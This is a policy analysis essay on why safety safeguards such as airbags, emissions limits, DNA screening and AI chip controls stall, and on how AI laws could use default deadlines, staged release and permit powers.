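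*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found that the share of federal lobbyists who worked on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once in the year rose from 11% in 2022 to 26%, or 3,570 people, in 2025. When each lobbyist is counted once per client, companies and trade groups accounted for 82% of the total. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

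These numbers measure lobbying effort and are a poor guide to its effect. Tanglis and O'Grady wrote for Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and they blame the lobbyists for Congress's failure to act. But their count includes lobbyists for hospitals and retailers, some of whom may have mentioned AI only once. The number of AI lobbyists was flat from 2020 to 2022 and rose by two-thirds in 2023, but Congress was not regulating frontier models before that rise either.

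Election spending is easier to judge because each race has a winner. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) covers twelve competitive races with results by 4 November 2026. Super PACs from the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, and their side lost nine of the twelve races. Crypto groups supplied about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million, so these results are weaker evidence about AI. But *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans supported by AI super PACs also lost.

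Campaign money can influence lawmakers without winning close races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the main crypto political committee won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The group gives small sums to safe candidates to reward loyalty and improve its win record. White thinks much of its leverage came from lawmakers' fear of it. A frightened chair of a legislative committee can stop a bill without holding a vote.

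Congress has not mandated DNA screening, but lobbying does not explain why. The established suppliers are a small group with a shared interest in a mandate, so by Olson's reasoning they should be effective lobbyists.

### Fear of a rival

American car rules applied to every new car sold in the country, including imports, so a carmaker that fitted airbags under a mandate lost nothing to competitors. Competition therefore cannot explain the delay. If anything, it was a reason to have a mandate, because a company that fitted airbags alone would have paid more for each one.

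Rivalry is a bigger obstacle between countries than within them, since nobody can impose a rule on both the United States and China. It could help explain the long argument over nuclear inspections and the absence of any international limit on AI development. But rivals can still reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. By then, each could detect the other's atmospheric tests with its own instruments.

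In the American debate over frontier models, competition with China is a stronger argument against a pause than against disclosure, because disclosure barely reduces a developer's lead.

### Whether voters reward prevention

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether politicians get credit for preventing harm. They combined presidential election results with records of disaster damage and federal spending for nearly all of the 3,141 American counties, covering the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They examined whether the president's party did better in a county when the federal government had spent more there on disaster relief, or on preparing for disasters, during the previous three years. They compared each county with itself over time to remove the effect of lasting differences between counties, and they adjusted for national swings.

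Relief won votes. In one of their main estimates, the contribution of relief to the party's share of the vote, in percentage points, was

0.454 × ln(1 + relief spending per person)

Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person therefore gained about 0.77 points (0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2)). At average spending levels, an extra vote cost roughly $27,000.

Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages, and the next project might prevent less damage per dollar. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness, a ratio of nearly 16 to 1.

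Voters gave no credit for preparedness projects even when they began and ended within one presidential term, so their indifference can't be explained only by benefits arriving after the politician has left. The type of payment mattered more than the timing. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but had no detectable effect when it paid for shared work such as clearing debris. Most AI safeguards would provide a shared benefit without paying individuals directly.

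Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters do not value prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69% would give prevention priority over relief, while 20% would put relief first. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. The support extended beyond surveys, since ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as others.

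The two findings are compatible. Gilens and colleagues told their respondents how prevention differs from relief and what a hypothetical governor had spent, whereas real voters may never hear about a new flood barrier. An official who prevents a disaster may therefore get little credit even from people who approve of prevention. The same could be true of AI. Polls find wide support for rules, but Segerie notes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that AI barely appears in most polls about which issues matter most to voters.

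Visible harm seems to speed up regulation, as fallout did before the 1963 test ban treaty and Grok's pictures did before the EU's ban on intimate-image tools.

Voters' short-sightedness does not explain why some legislatures regulate before a disaster. California and New York passed preventive AI laws in 2025 while Congress did not, and there is little reason to think their voters are much more far-sighted than voters elsewhere.

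### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea of a policy window in the 1980s, and Signé (2026) summarises it in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, a review for the Brookings Institution. In Kingdon's account, recognition of a problem, work on solutions and political conditions develop separately, and a measure can advance during a policy window, a short period when all three come together. A crisis, an election or a persistent advocate can open one.

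Signé also reports Thomas Birkland's finding that a disaster is more likely to create an opportunity for new policy where the public already cares about the subject, the cause and the harm are clear, and organised groups are ready to use the opportunity. The Grok episode met these conditions well. When AI leaders warned of catastrophe in September 2026, the harm they feared had not happened, and no bill had enough support to pass.

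Later researchers distinguished the window in which an issue reaches the agenda from the window in which legislators adopt a measure. The distinction fits Congress in September 2026, when AI was high on the agenda but legislators were not ready to adopt anything.

Public attention may also influence lawmakers only on some subjects. Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff, who found that social media discussion of AI and the economy preceded congressional attention to the subject, but discussion of AI ethics did not.

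Only two of the eight safeguards, the partial test ban and the chip measures, advanced soon after a crisis or scandal, and the chip measures were already heading for the defence bill. A court revived the airbag. Kingdon's theory can accommodate that, but critics have complained that the theory is hard to test because it can fit nearly any success. If the only evidence for a policy window is that a law passed, the window does not explain why it passed. Inferring a lack of political will from a law's failure has the same problem.

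### Weak agencies

A lack of political will does not explain why the European standards are missing. Legislators had already passed the AI Act, and more votes in Parliament would not have finished the drafting, though deciding earlier to prepare substitutes might have helped. The governments that took more than ten months to name an authority have a weaker excuse.

Other research suggests that shortages of expertise are widespread:

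- *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a warning about a "severe shortage" of federal staff who understand AI, which it links to uncompetitive pay. It adds that a regulator needs more detailed knowledge to write a more detailed rule.
- *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the shortage especially acute for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The staff of the EU's AI Office work across six units, one of which is called "AI for Societal Good", so total headcount overstates how many people enforce the Act.
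- *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes "formidable" difficulties for national authorities that have to run sandboxes, in which companies try out systems under supervision. Officials need technical, legal and human rights expertise for the same case.

Weak capacity can result from weak political will. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security has not received enough money to enforce chip controls, although those controls often have bipartisan support. Congress sets the bureau's budget, so legislators were evidently more willing to endorse the controls than to fund their enforcement.

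Capacity explains little about whether the American rules passed. The airbag regulator had no sudden increase in engineers when Brock Adams replaced William Coleman in 1977, and the chip bill and the DNA policy advanced despite shortages of staff or money.

### Disagreement, and who has the information

Honest doubt is hard to tell from self-interest, because a company with money at stake can raise the same objections as a neutral expert. People who argue against their own interests are more convincing, which is why Hans Bethe's support for the muffling theory and the catalyst suppliers' warnings about production carried weight. But doubt about benefits cannot explain why Coleman suspended the airbag requirement, because he expected airbags to save thousands of lives.

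The firms that would pay for a safeguard usually know the most about whether it works. Carmakers ran most of the tests on catalytic converters, Nvidia knows what its chips can do, and AI developers decide what outside evaluators may see. Regulators risk ordering something impossible if they ignore these firms, or waiting years without good reason if they trust them.

The objections to these rules were often sound. Carmakers were right about the crash-test dummy and the 1975 exhaust deadline, and GM was right that airbags could hurt children. European firms had good reason to complain about missing standards, and opponents of SB 1047 could fairly point out that nobody knew how to prove a model safe.

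In most of these cases, however, the objection applied to a date, a test or the most demanding version of the safeguard. Engineers could redesign the dummy and add a sensor to protect children, and AI developers can publish a safety plan without proving that a model is safe.

Companies may know the most about AI, but they cited fewer sources than universities and civil society groups did when commenting on federal AI proposals. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the citations and compared comments of equal length. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Universities also cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did.

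Companies also did not cite their own work more often than other groups did, though Tran and colleagues had expected them to. But trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so firms may leave the formal argument to their associations.

This is good evidence that companies do not overwhelm regulators with studies in public comments. They may still have an information advantage, because they can describe unpublished test results without citing anything and can talk to officials privately. A comment with few sources may also be harder to check than one with many.

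### Problems with the comparison

All eight cases involve a delay or a long dispute, so they are a biased sample. They cannot show how often safeguards are delayed or disputed, or how often political will is the reason. Testing whether a factor such as lobbying explains the delays would also require a comparison with safeguards that passed on time. If lobbyists fought nine out of ten safeguards in both groups, lobbying would not explain why some were delayed.

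Contrasts within the cases are better evidence than a count of how many delayed safeguards had powerful opponents. Adams reversed Coleman's decision within months, though the technology was the same, and California acted on the same companies that Congress left alone. Some measures also moved quickly, including the rule on rented chips and the EU's ban on intimate-image tools.

The sample also favors safeguards that eventually worked, because people remember those and few campaign for devices that never did. This second bias is harder to remove. A fairer sample would include more failures like California's first quotas for zero-emission cars, and would probably make the engineers' objections look stronger.

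Hindsight also makes the airbag's supporters look wiser than they were. Airbags saved lives, but far fewer than Coleman expected. It is fairer to judge officials by what they knew when they decided. Coleman still looks bad by that standard, because he accepted the case for airbags himself. A senator who wanted better evidence before voting for the test ban in 1999 looks much more reasonable.

In the newer cases, nobody yet knows how many attacks DNA screening will prevent, or how many disasters AI testing would. An analyst can find out what is blocking a safeguard without knowing whether it is worth having, but calling the delay a failure requires an argument that the safeguard is worthwhile.

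The most serious problem is that AI models change much faster than car parts. Airbags changed little between 1976 and 1984. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability halved every year, it would fall by a factor of 256 over the same eight years, and a computing-power threshold that was sensible at the start would be useless by the end. Tests also stop being informative once models pass them. The safeguards listed as "workable" in the table that rely on such thresholds or tests are therefore workable only for a limited time, and a slow legislature may act too late.

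Some AI safeguards become outdated more slowly. Pings depend on the speed of light, which does not change, and a duty to report accidents makes sense however capable the models become. Safeguards can also improve quickly, as Britain's AI Security Institute found when it tried to get round them. The older cases are therefore a better guide to inspections and reporting than to thresholds and tests.

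### A rule of thumb

In a new case, if someone already uses the safeguard outside a trial, it probably still needs a decision by someone with the power to require it. If nobody uses it, but someone is under serious pressure or receiving serious money to get it ready, the safeguard itself is probably not ready yet. If nobody has that pressure or money either, the problem is again likely to be political, because few people will finish a safeguard that nobody has asked for.

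| Case and date | In use? | Pressure or money to finish it? | Diagnosis | Does the evidence agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbags, 1970 | No | Yes | Means not ready | Yes |
| Airbags, 1977 | Yes | | Will | Yes |
| Exhaust limits, 1969 | No | No | Will | Yes |
| Exhaust limits, 1973 | No | Yes | Means not ready | Yes |
| Full test ban, 1963 | No | Yes | Means not ready | Unclear |
| Full test ban, 1975 | Yes | | Will | Yes |
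| DNA screening, 2012 | Yes | | Will | Yes |
| Chip location checks, June 2026 | Yes | | Will | Yes |
| Compulsory federal access to test models, 2025 | Yes | | Will | Yes |
| EU high-risk duties, early 2026 | No | Yes | Means not ready | Yes |
| High ceiling on training runs, 2026 | No | Very little | Will | Yes |

The rule would have been right in ten of these eleven situations, with one unclear. That overstates its accuracy, because the rule was drawn from the same cases and some of the verdicts are matters of judgement. Blaming political will every time would have been right in seven of the eleven. The rule would also have been right in three situations where the means were not ready: airbags in 1970, exhaust limits in 1973 and the European standards in early 2026. It covers only whether a safeguard comes into force, so an agency's staff and budget need a separate check.

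## What follows for the design of AI rules

The remedy for a missing safeguard depends on what is holding it back.

| What is missing | What could help | Where this applies in AI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Bills and test methods drafted in advance, and alliances with firms that gain from equal rules | A federal duty to report incidents, DNA screening for private buyers | Overreaction after a crisis, rules that suit the allies |
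| Staff, laboratories or standards | Money and hiring before duties begin, and a substitute for late standards | EU rules for high-risk systems, following up suspicious chip locations | Idle staff if the law fails, compliance on paper if it starts too soon |
| Technology | Pilots, duties that grow in stages, technology-forcing rules where a prototype exists | Showing that a model is safe, verifying a low limit on training | Forcing rules that fail |

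### Preparing for a vote

Before anyone in power is interested, supporters of a safeguard can draft the bill, find out what the safeguard costs and settle how an agency would check compliance. In September 2026, when AI leaders were warning of catastrophe, a senior Republican senator saw no solution ready for a vote. Better preparation might not have won the votes, but it would have removed that reason for waiting.

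A U.S. House bill, *H.R. 7389* (2026), would make some of this preparation routine for car safety. It would have NHTSA publish the state of the research behind each safety rule it plans and report whether carmakers or other experts have already developed tests it could use. A similar list for AI would show which safeguards mainly need a decision.

Allies with money at stake can help too, as the insurer State Farm did with airbags and established suppliers have tried to with DNA screening. In AI, they might include insurers, firms that sell security testing, and developers that already publish safety plans while their rivals do not. These allies will prefer rules that hurt their competitors, so legislators should check what a proposal would cost a small newcomer.

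After a frightening incident, legislators may also pass a bad law, such as a ban on whatever was in the news or an old bill that addresses a different problem. A draft that critics have already had a year to attack is safer than one written in a week. Any untested provision should expire unless legislators renew it.

### Paying for staff before duties begin

In 1976 Congress told the EPA to write rules for hazardous waste within 18 months. Hill's *An Overview of RCRA* (1991), a guide to that law by an EPA lawyer, recounts that the Carter administration gave the programme's funding low priority. The agency missed the deadline, campaigners sued, and the rules came out between 1980 and 1982 under a court order.

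When Congress rewrote the law in 1984, it authorised $70 million for general costs in the next fiscal year and separate money for criminal investigators. Congress still has to provide the money each year, but an authorisation at least makes legislators consider what enforcement will cost.

An AI law could give a testing centre its budget and hiring powers a year or two before companies' duties begin. If the law failed or changed, the government would have paid some staff for unneeded work, but that is a small loss compared with having a rule nobody can enforce.

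AI rules that rely on technical standards need a substitute in case the standards are late. If the EU's AI Act had required the Commission to publish common specifications six months before the high-risk duties began, the case for postponing those duties would have been weaker.

### Deadlines with a default

By 1984 Congress had lost patience with the EPA, whose leaders under President Reagan had delayed more of the rules and become involved in a scandal over mismanagement and favouritism. Congress responded with what lawyers call a hammer, a clause under which a strict default takes effect if an agency misses its deadline.

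The U.S. Congress's *Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984* required the EPA to set treatment standards, in batches, for the wastes it already classed as hazardous. If the agency had not dealt with a waste by 8 May 1990, companies could no longer bury it, even after treating it. They could not stockpile it either, because the act allowed storage only to collect enough for treatment, recovery or disposal. Companies that might otherwise have welcomed a delay therefore needed the EPA to finish the standards.

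The act had softer defaults for two batches due in August 1988 and June 1989. If the EPA missed those dates, a company could still use a landfill that met the standards for new ones, as long as it certified that it had looked for treatment and found no practical alternative. This made it easy to comply only on paper, since the company itself judged what was practical.

Hill concluded that the hammers were effective and that the EPA had issued all its treatment standards on time. But Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. WASTE DISPOSAL DEADLINES APPROACHING* (1990) reports that the agency missed the 1988 and 1989 deadlines. The two accounts are compatible if the EPA issued rules on time but left out many wastes. The EPA's *Final Rule for Land Disposal Restrictions for Second Third Scheduled Waste* supports this reading because it applied the soft default to wastes that still had no standard.

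By March 1990 the agency had set standards for 121 wastes and had more than 415 left. EPA (1990) announced the last rule on 8 May, the day of the deadline, and estimated that it would cost industry $350 million to $440 million a year.

The act also gave the EPA six months to set a standard for each waste it listed after 1984, but with no automatic consequence for missing the deadline. EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* acknowledges that the agency missed those deadlines. The Environmental Defense Fund sued, and the EPA issued the remaining standards in four sets of rules between 1991 and 1998. The comparison with the older wastes is imperfect, because Congress allowed five and a half years for those. Still, the agency finished the standards that carried an automatic consequence and did not finish most of the others on time, which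 suggests that the consequence of missing a deadline matters more than the deadline itself.

The hammer also let the EPA postpone the ban on burying a waste by up to two years if the country lacked the capacity to treat it. If a default had no such exception, legislators would probably repeal it as soon as it threatened to shut down an industry, but an exception without a limit would make the default meaningless.

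A default can be an interim standard instead of a ban. The 1984 act required new landfills to have at least two liners, and three feet of compacted clay qualified as the lower one until the EPA wrote detailed rules. Builders could start at once with a method they understood.

Hammers, the default rules that take effect if an agency misses a deadline, can lock in details too early. *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, a law article from the time, compares much of the act's text to regulations that an agency would normally write. Congress even included a clause about landfills in Alabama. Waste liners improve slowly, but a threshold for AI training could be out of date within a few years. An AI law could set the deadline, the default and the safety valve, and let a regulator update the numbers.

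### A deadline without one

In 2023, 12,429 Americans died in crashes involving a driver over the usual alcohol limit. In 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to require technology that detects a drunk driver without any action by the driver and then prevents or limits use of the car. The rule was due by 15 November 2024, with an extension of up to three years allowed if a standard could not meet the ordinary legal requirements.

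If NHTSA was late in issuing the rule, it had to report to Congress every year until it did. It sent one report in December 2024. The next, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (NHTSA, 2026), came late, in February 2026, and gave no date for the rule. According to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the mandate, NHTSA had still not issued the rule by late October 2026.

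NHTSA often misses such deadlines. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* reports that between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered the agency to issue 22 rules. By 2022 the agency had issued six of them, all late.

A hammer provision might have helped with some of those rules, but the drunk-driving rule faces a real technical obstacle. Two NHTSA reviews in 2024 found no product on sale that detects drunkenness both accurately and passively.

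The device would also need to be extremely accurate. Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, and by one estimate drove drunk 127 million times in 2020. A device that judged 99.9% of drivers correctly, drunk or sober, would stop about 127 million drunk trips a year, but also about 227 million sober ones, so nearly two-thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober. NHTSA puts the errors at "millions to tens of millions", which seems too low if the 99.9% rate applies to every trip. To stop no more than a million sober trips a year, the device could misjudge only about one sober driver in 227,000.

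NHTSA also lacks an objective test, the same problem the court found with the airbag dummy in 1972. It has built a prototype that imitates a drunk person's breath, but no production car has a passive alcohol sensor to try it on.

The EPA had an easier job because it could base its standards on treatments already in use, such as incineration. If Congress had banned the sale of cars without a detector starting in 2024, no carmaker could have complied, and Congress would surely have had to lift the ban.

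A more credible default would have used existing equipment. Cameras that watch for drowsy or inattentive drivers are becoming common, and Congress could have required carmakers to adapt them to warn a driver who seemed impaired. A mistaken warning does a sober driver much less harm than a car that won't move. Many drunk drivers would ignore the warnings, so the requirement might save few lives at first, but the cameras would give engineers data from ordinary driving.

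### Forcing technology in stages

Technology-forcing rules can work when engineers already have a device to improve, as they did with the catalytic converter. California tried such a rule for electric cars in 1990, when batteries were heavy and expensive. According to the California Air Resources Board's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking*, zero-emission cars had to make up 2% of the cars each large carmaker produced for the state from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003.

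The California Air Resources Board had ordered a progress report by spring 1992 and at least every two years after that. In 1996 it suspended the early quotas but kept the 10% requirement for 2003. In its announcement, *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB*, the board promised more than 800,000 electric vehicles on the state's roads by 2010.

The California Air Resources Board loosened the rule again in 1998. Its *ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions* records that it later upheld the mandate but worried about supply, demand and cost. In March 2003 the board outlined changes that would let companies sell more hybrids and hydrogen cars instead, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Drops Electric Car Requirements* (2003).

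*The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* (Collantes and Sperling, 2008) calls the rule one of the most daring and controversial air quality policies ever adopted, and notes that some consider it a failure. Regular reviews let the board correct its mistake without abandoning the aim. But each retreat gave carmakers reason to hope that resisting the next target would work.

A staged rule limits the damage from a bad forecast, because a company advances to the next stage only after showing that its product works. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, describes this approach for driverless vehicles. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can sell rides. Each testing stage requires at least 50,000 miles for a car or 500,000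 for a heavy truck, and the company must prepare a structured argument that its vehicles are safe.

Test mileage mainly catches obvious faults. If a car drives 50,000 miles without a crash, testers can be 95% confident only that it crashes less than once in about 17,000 miles. The same arithmetic limits tests of AI models. Some faults will appear only after the public starts using the product.

A law could let a developer release a new model to a few hundred vetted users, then to business customers and finally to everyone. Each step would depend on test results and on any incidents during the previous step. Developers already do some of this voluntarily. The law would have to treat publishing a model for download as the last step, because the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

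### Powers in place before an emergency

California's driverless-car rules also show how fast a regulator can act when it already has the power. On 5 November 2026, three cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

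KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" after restrictions in May had not solved the problem. The order restricting freeway operations stays in force until Waymo shows that it has taken effective action, which puts the burden of proof on the company. Waymo kept its taxis running on city streets and stopped freeway rides in other states too, where the order does not apply.

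The DMV had held this power for barely six months. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that before then the DMV could punish a company that broke its rules only by suspending or revoking its permit, and it seldom did. In August 2023, when Cruise's driverless cars were blocking emergency vehicles, the DMV had to settle for Cruise voluntarily halving its fleet. That October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the DMV withdrew the company's driverless permit.

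Under the new rules, the DMV can limit how many cars operate, on which roads, at what hours and in what weather, or require a human in the vehicle. A regulator is more likely to use a power that fits the problem than one that might close the company. But the rules took 20 months to go from first draft to final version, so such powers have to exist before an emergency.

No American agency issues permits for frontier models. If one caused serious harm, officials could ask its developer for help, sue under existing law or wait for Congress. An agency that issued permits could order the developer to switch off one ability, such as acting on outside websites, and leave the rest of the service running.

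Standing powers also carry risks. Waymo claims that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that is also true on freeways, the ban makes some journeys more dangerous, because passengers will take human-driven cars instead. The DMV set no date for deciding whether Waymo has fixed the problem. The law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the regulations do not define "unreasonable risk", one of the grounds for revoking a permit.

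A government could use vague powers over AI to punish a company it disliked. A permit law should therefore require the government to give written reasons for its decisions, consider a company's proposed fix by a set deadline, and provide a fast appeal.

### Who decides what is feasible

NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking gave carmakers until September 2029 to install better systems. In late November 2026, the agency proposed to move the deadline to September 2031 (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Its administrator said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. A road safety group called the delay unnecessary (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

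An outsider cannot easily tell who is right. The agency wrote the rule, judges whether carmakers can meet it and can postpone it, while the carmakers do much of the development.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 partly separated these roles by letting the National Academy of Sciences block a delay. An AI law could likewise name an outside body to decide whether a safeguard is ready. The body would need the power to demand companies' test data, and its members should have no stake in its decision. Experts without ties to the industry may be hard to find, and a cautious panel could cause more delay.

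A government laboratory could help the panel and everyone else by publishing how it tests a safeguard and how each product performed, while keeping the test questions secret. If the safeguard must operate continuously, as chip location checks do, an outside operator should run it and report failures.

Ratings can encourage firms to improve before any rule requires it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans to count features that guard against risky behaviour, such as drunk driving, towards its top safety award by 2030. NHTSA is considering including detection technology in its own ratings. A tester can rate products without deciding how good is good enough, so it can start sooner than a regulator. But ratings put little pressure on a company whose customers don't care about the score.

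### What funding conditions can reach

Governments can attach safeguards to their grants and contracts without a new law, as NSTM-6 did for DNA buyers. Agencies could buy AI only from developers that report serious incidents and allow outside testing. This would be quick to introduce, and the threat of losing a large contract could be a strong incentive to comply.

But the condition would not bind a developer that sold nothing to the government, and the next administration could drop it. It therefore works best as a trial of a rule that legislators could later extend to all developers.

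Congress can also put instructions in an agency's budget. When it approved spending for 2023, it told NHTSA to prioritise the drunk-driving rule and to report if a shortage of money or staff was delaying it, as NHTSA noted in a report that year. In January 2026, the House rejected an attempt to block the mandate's funding, according to Dallas Express' *Ready for Your Next Car to Decide If You're Too Impaired*. Neither step led to a rule, because money could not immediately produce an accurate sensor.

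### Redrafting a duty on chip exporters

A bill might give exporters one year to ensure, "to the maximum extent practicable", that advanced AI chips stay in the locations the government has approved. An exporter could send its customers a questionnaire and claim that anything more was impracticable. The government would then have to prove otherwise in court, and the exporter would control most of the evidence. The Chip Security Act's limit to "feasible and appropriate" techniques raises a similar problem.

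A redraft could keep the one-year deadline but replace the vague duty.

| | Original duty | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| What exporters must do | Whatever is practicable | Sell only to sites that accept monthly pings or surprise inspections |
| Who decides what works | The exporter, then perhaps a court | A panel appointed by the National Academies, by month 9 |
| If the Commerce Department sets no standard | Exporters keep using their own judgement | The pings or inspections become compulsory in month 12 |
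| Longest delay | No clear limit | Six months, once, and only if the panel finds that neither method works |
| Review | None | Month 30, then every two years |

During the first eight months, an outside operator would test pings at large and small data centres in several countries. Testers would secretly move 60 chips and try to make them appear not to have moved. If the system caught all 60, the panel could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 5% (3 ÷ 60) of chips moved in the same ways. If it missed one, that limit would rise to about 8%. The panel might require that the system catch all 60 and that at least 98% of the chips left in place answer on time each month.

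Some chips would fail to respond for innocent reasons, so the default would give owners ten days to explain before inspectors visited. If pings failed the trial, exporters would have to use surprise inspections, which require no new technology. The same law would need to fund inspectors at Commerce.

The default gives exporters a reason to help Commerce write a workable standard on time, as the waste hammer did for producers of hazardous waste. But it only protects against delay. Commerce could still publish an almost empty standard on the last day of the year, so any standard it chose should have to pass the same test with the moved chips.

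At each review, the panel would publish the number of false alarms, the number of smuggled chips found and the cost to honest buyers. Commerce could then replace the method, but the existing one would stay in force until it did. This would keep the safeguard from lapsing through neglect, but an outdated check might stay in place too long.

The redraft would still have weaknesses. A hired team with 60 chips is a much easier opponent than a government with billions of dollars. Some foreign buyers might choose another supplier rather than accept either pings or inspections. If the default stopped a large share of legitimate exports, companies would ask Congress to repeal it, and they would have a good case.
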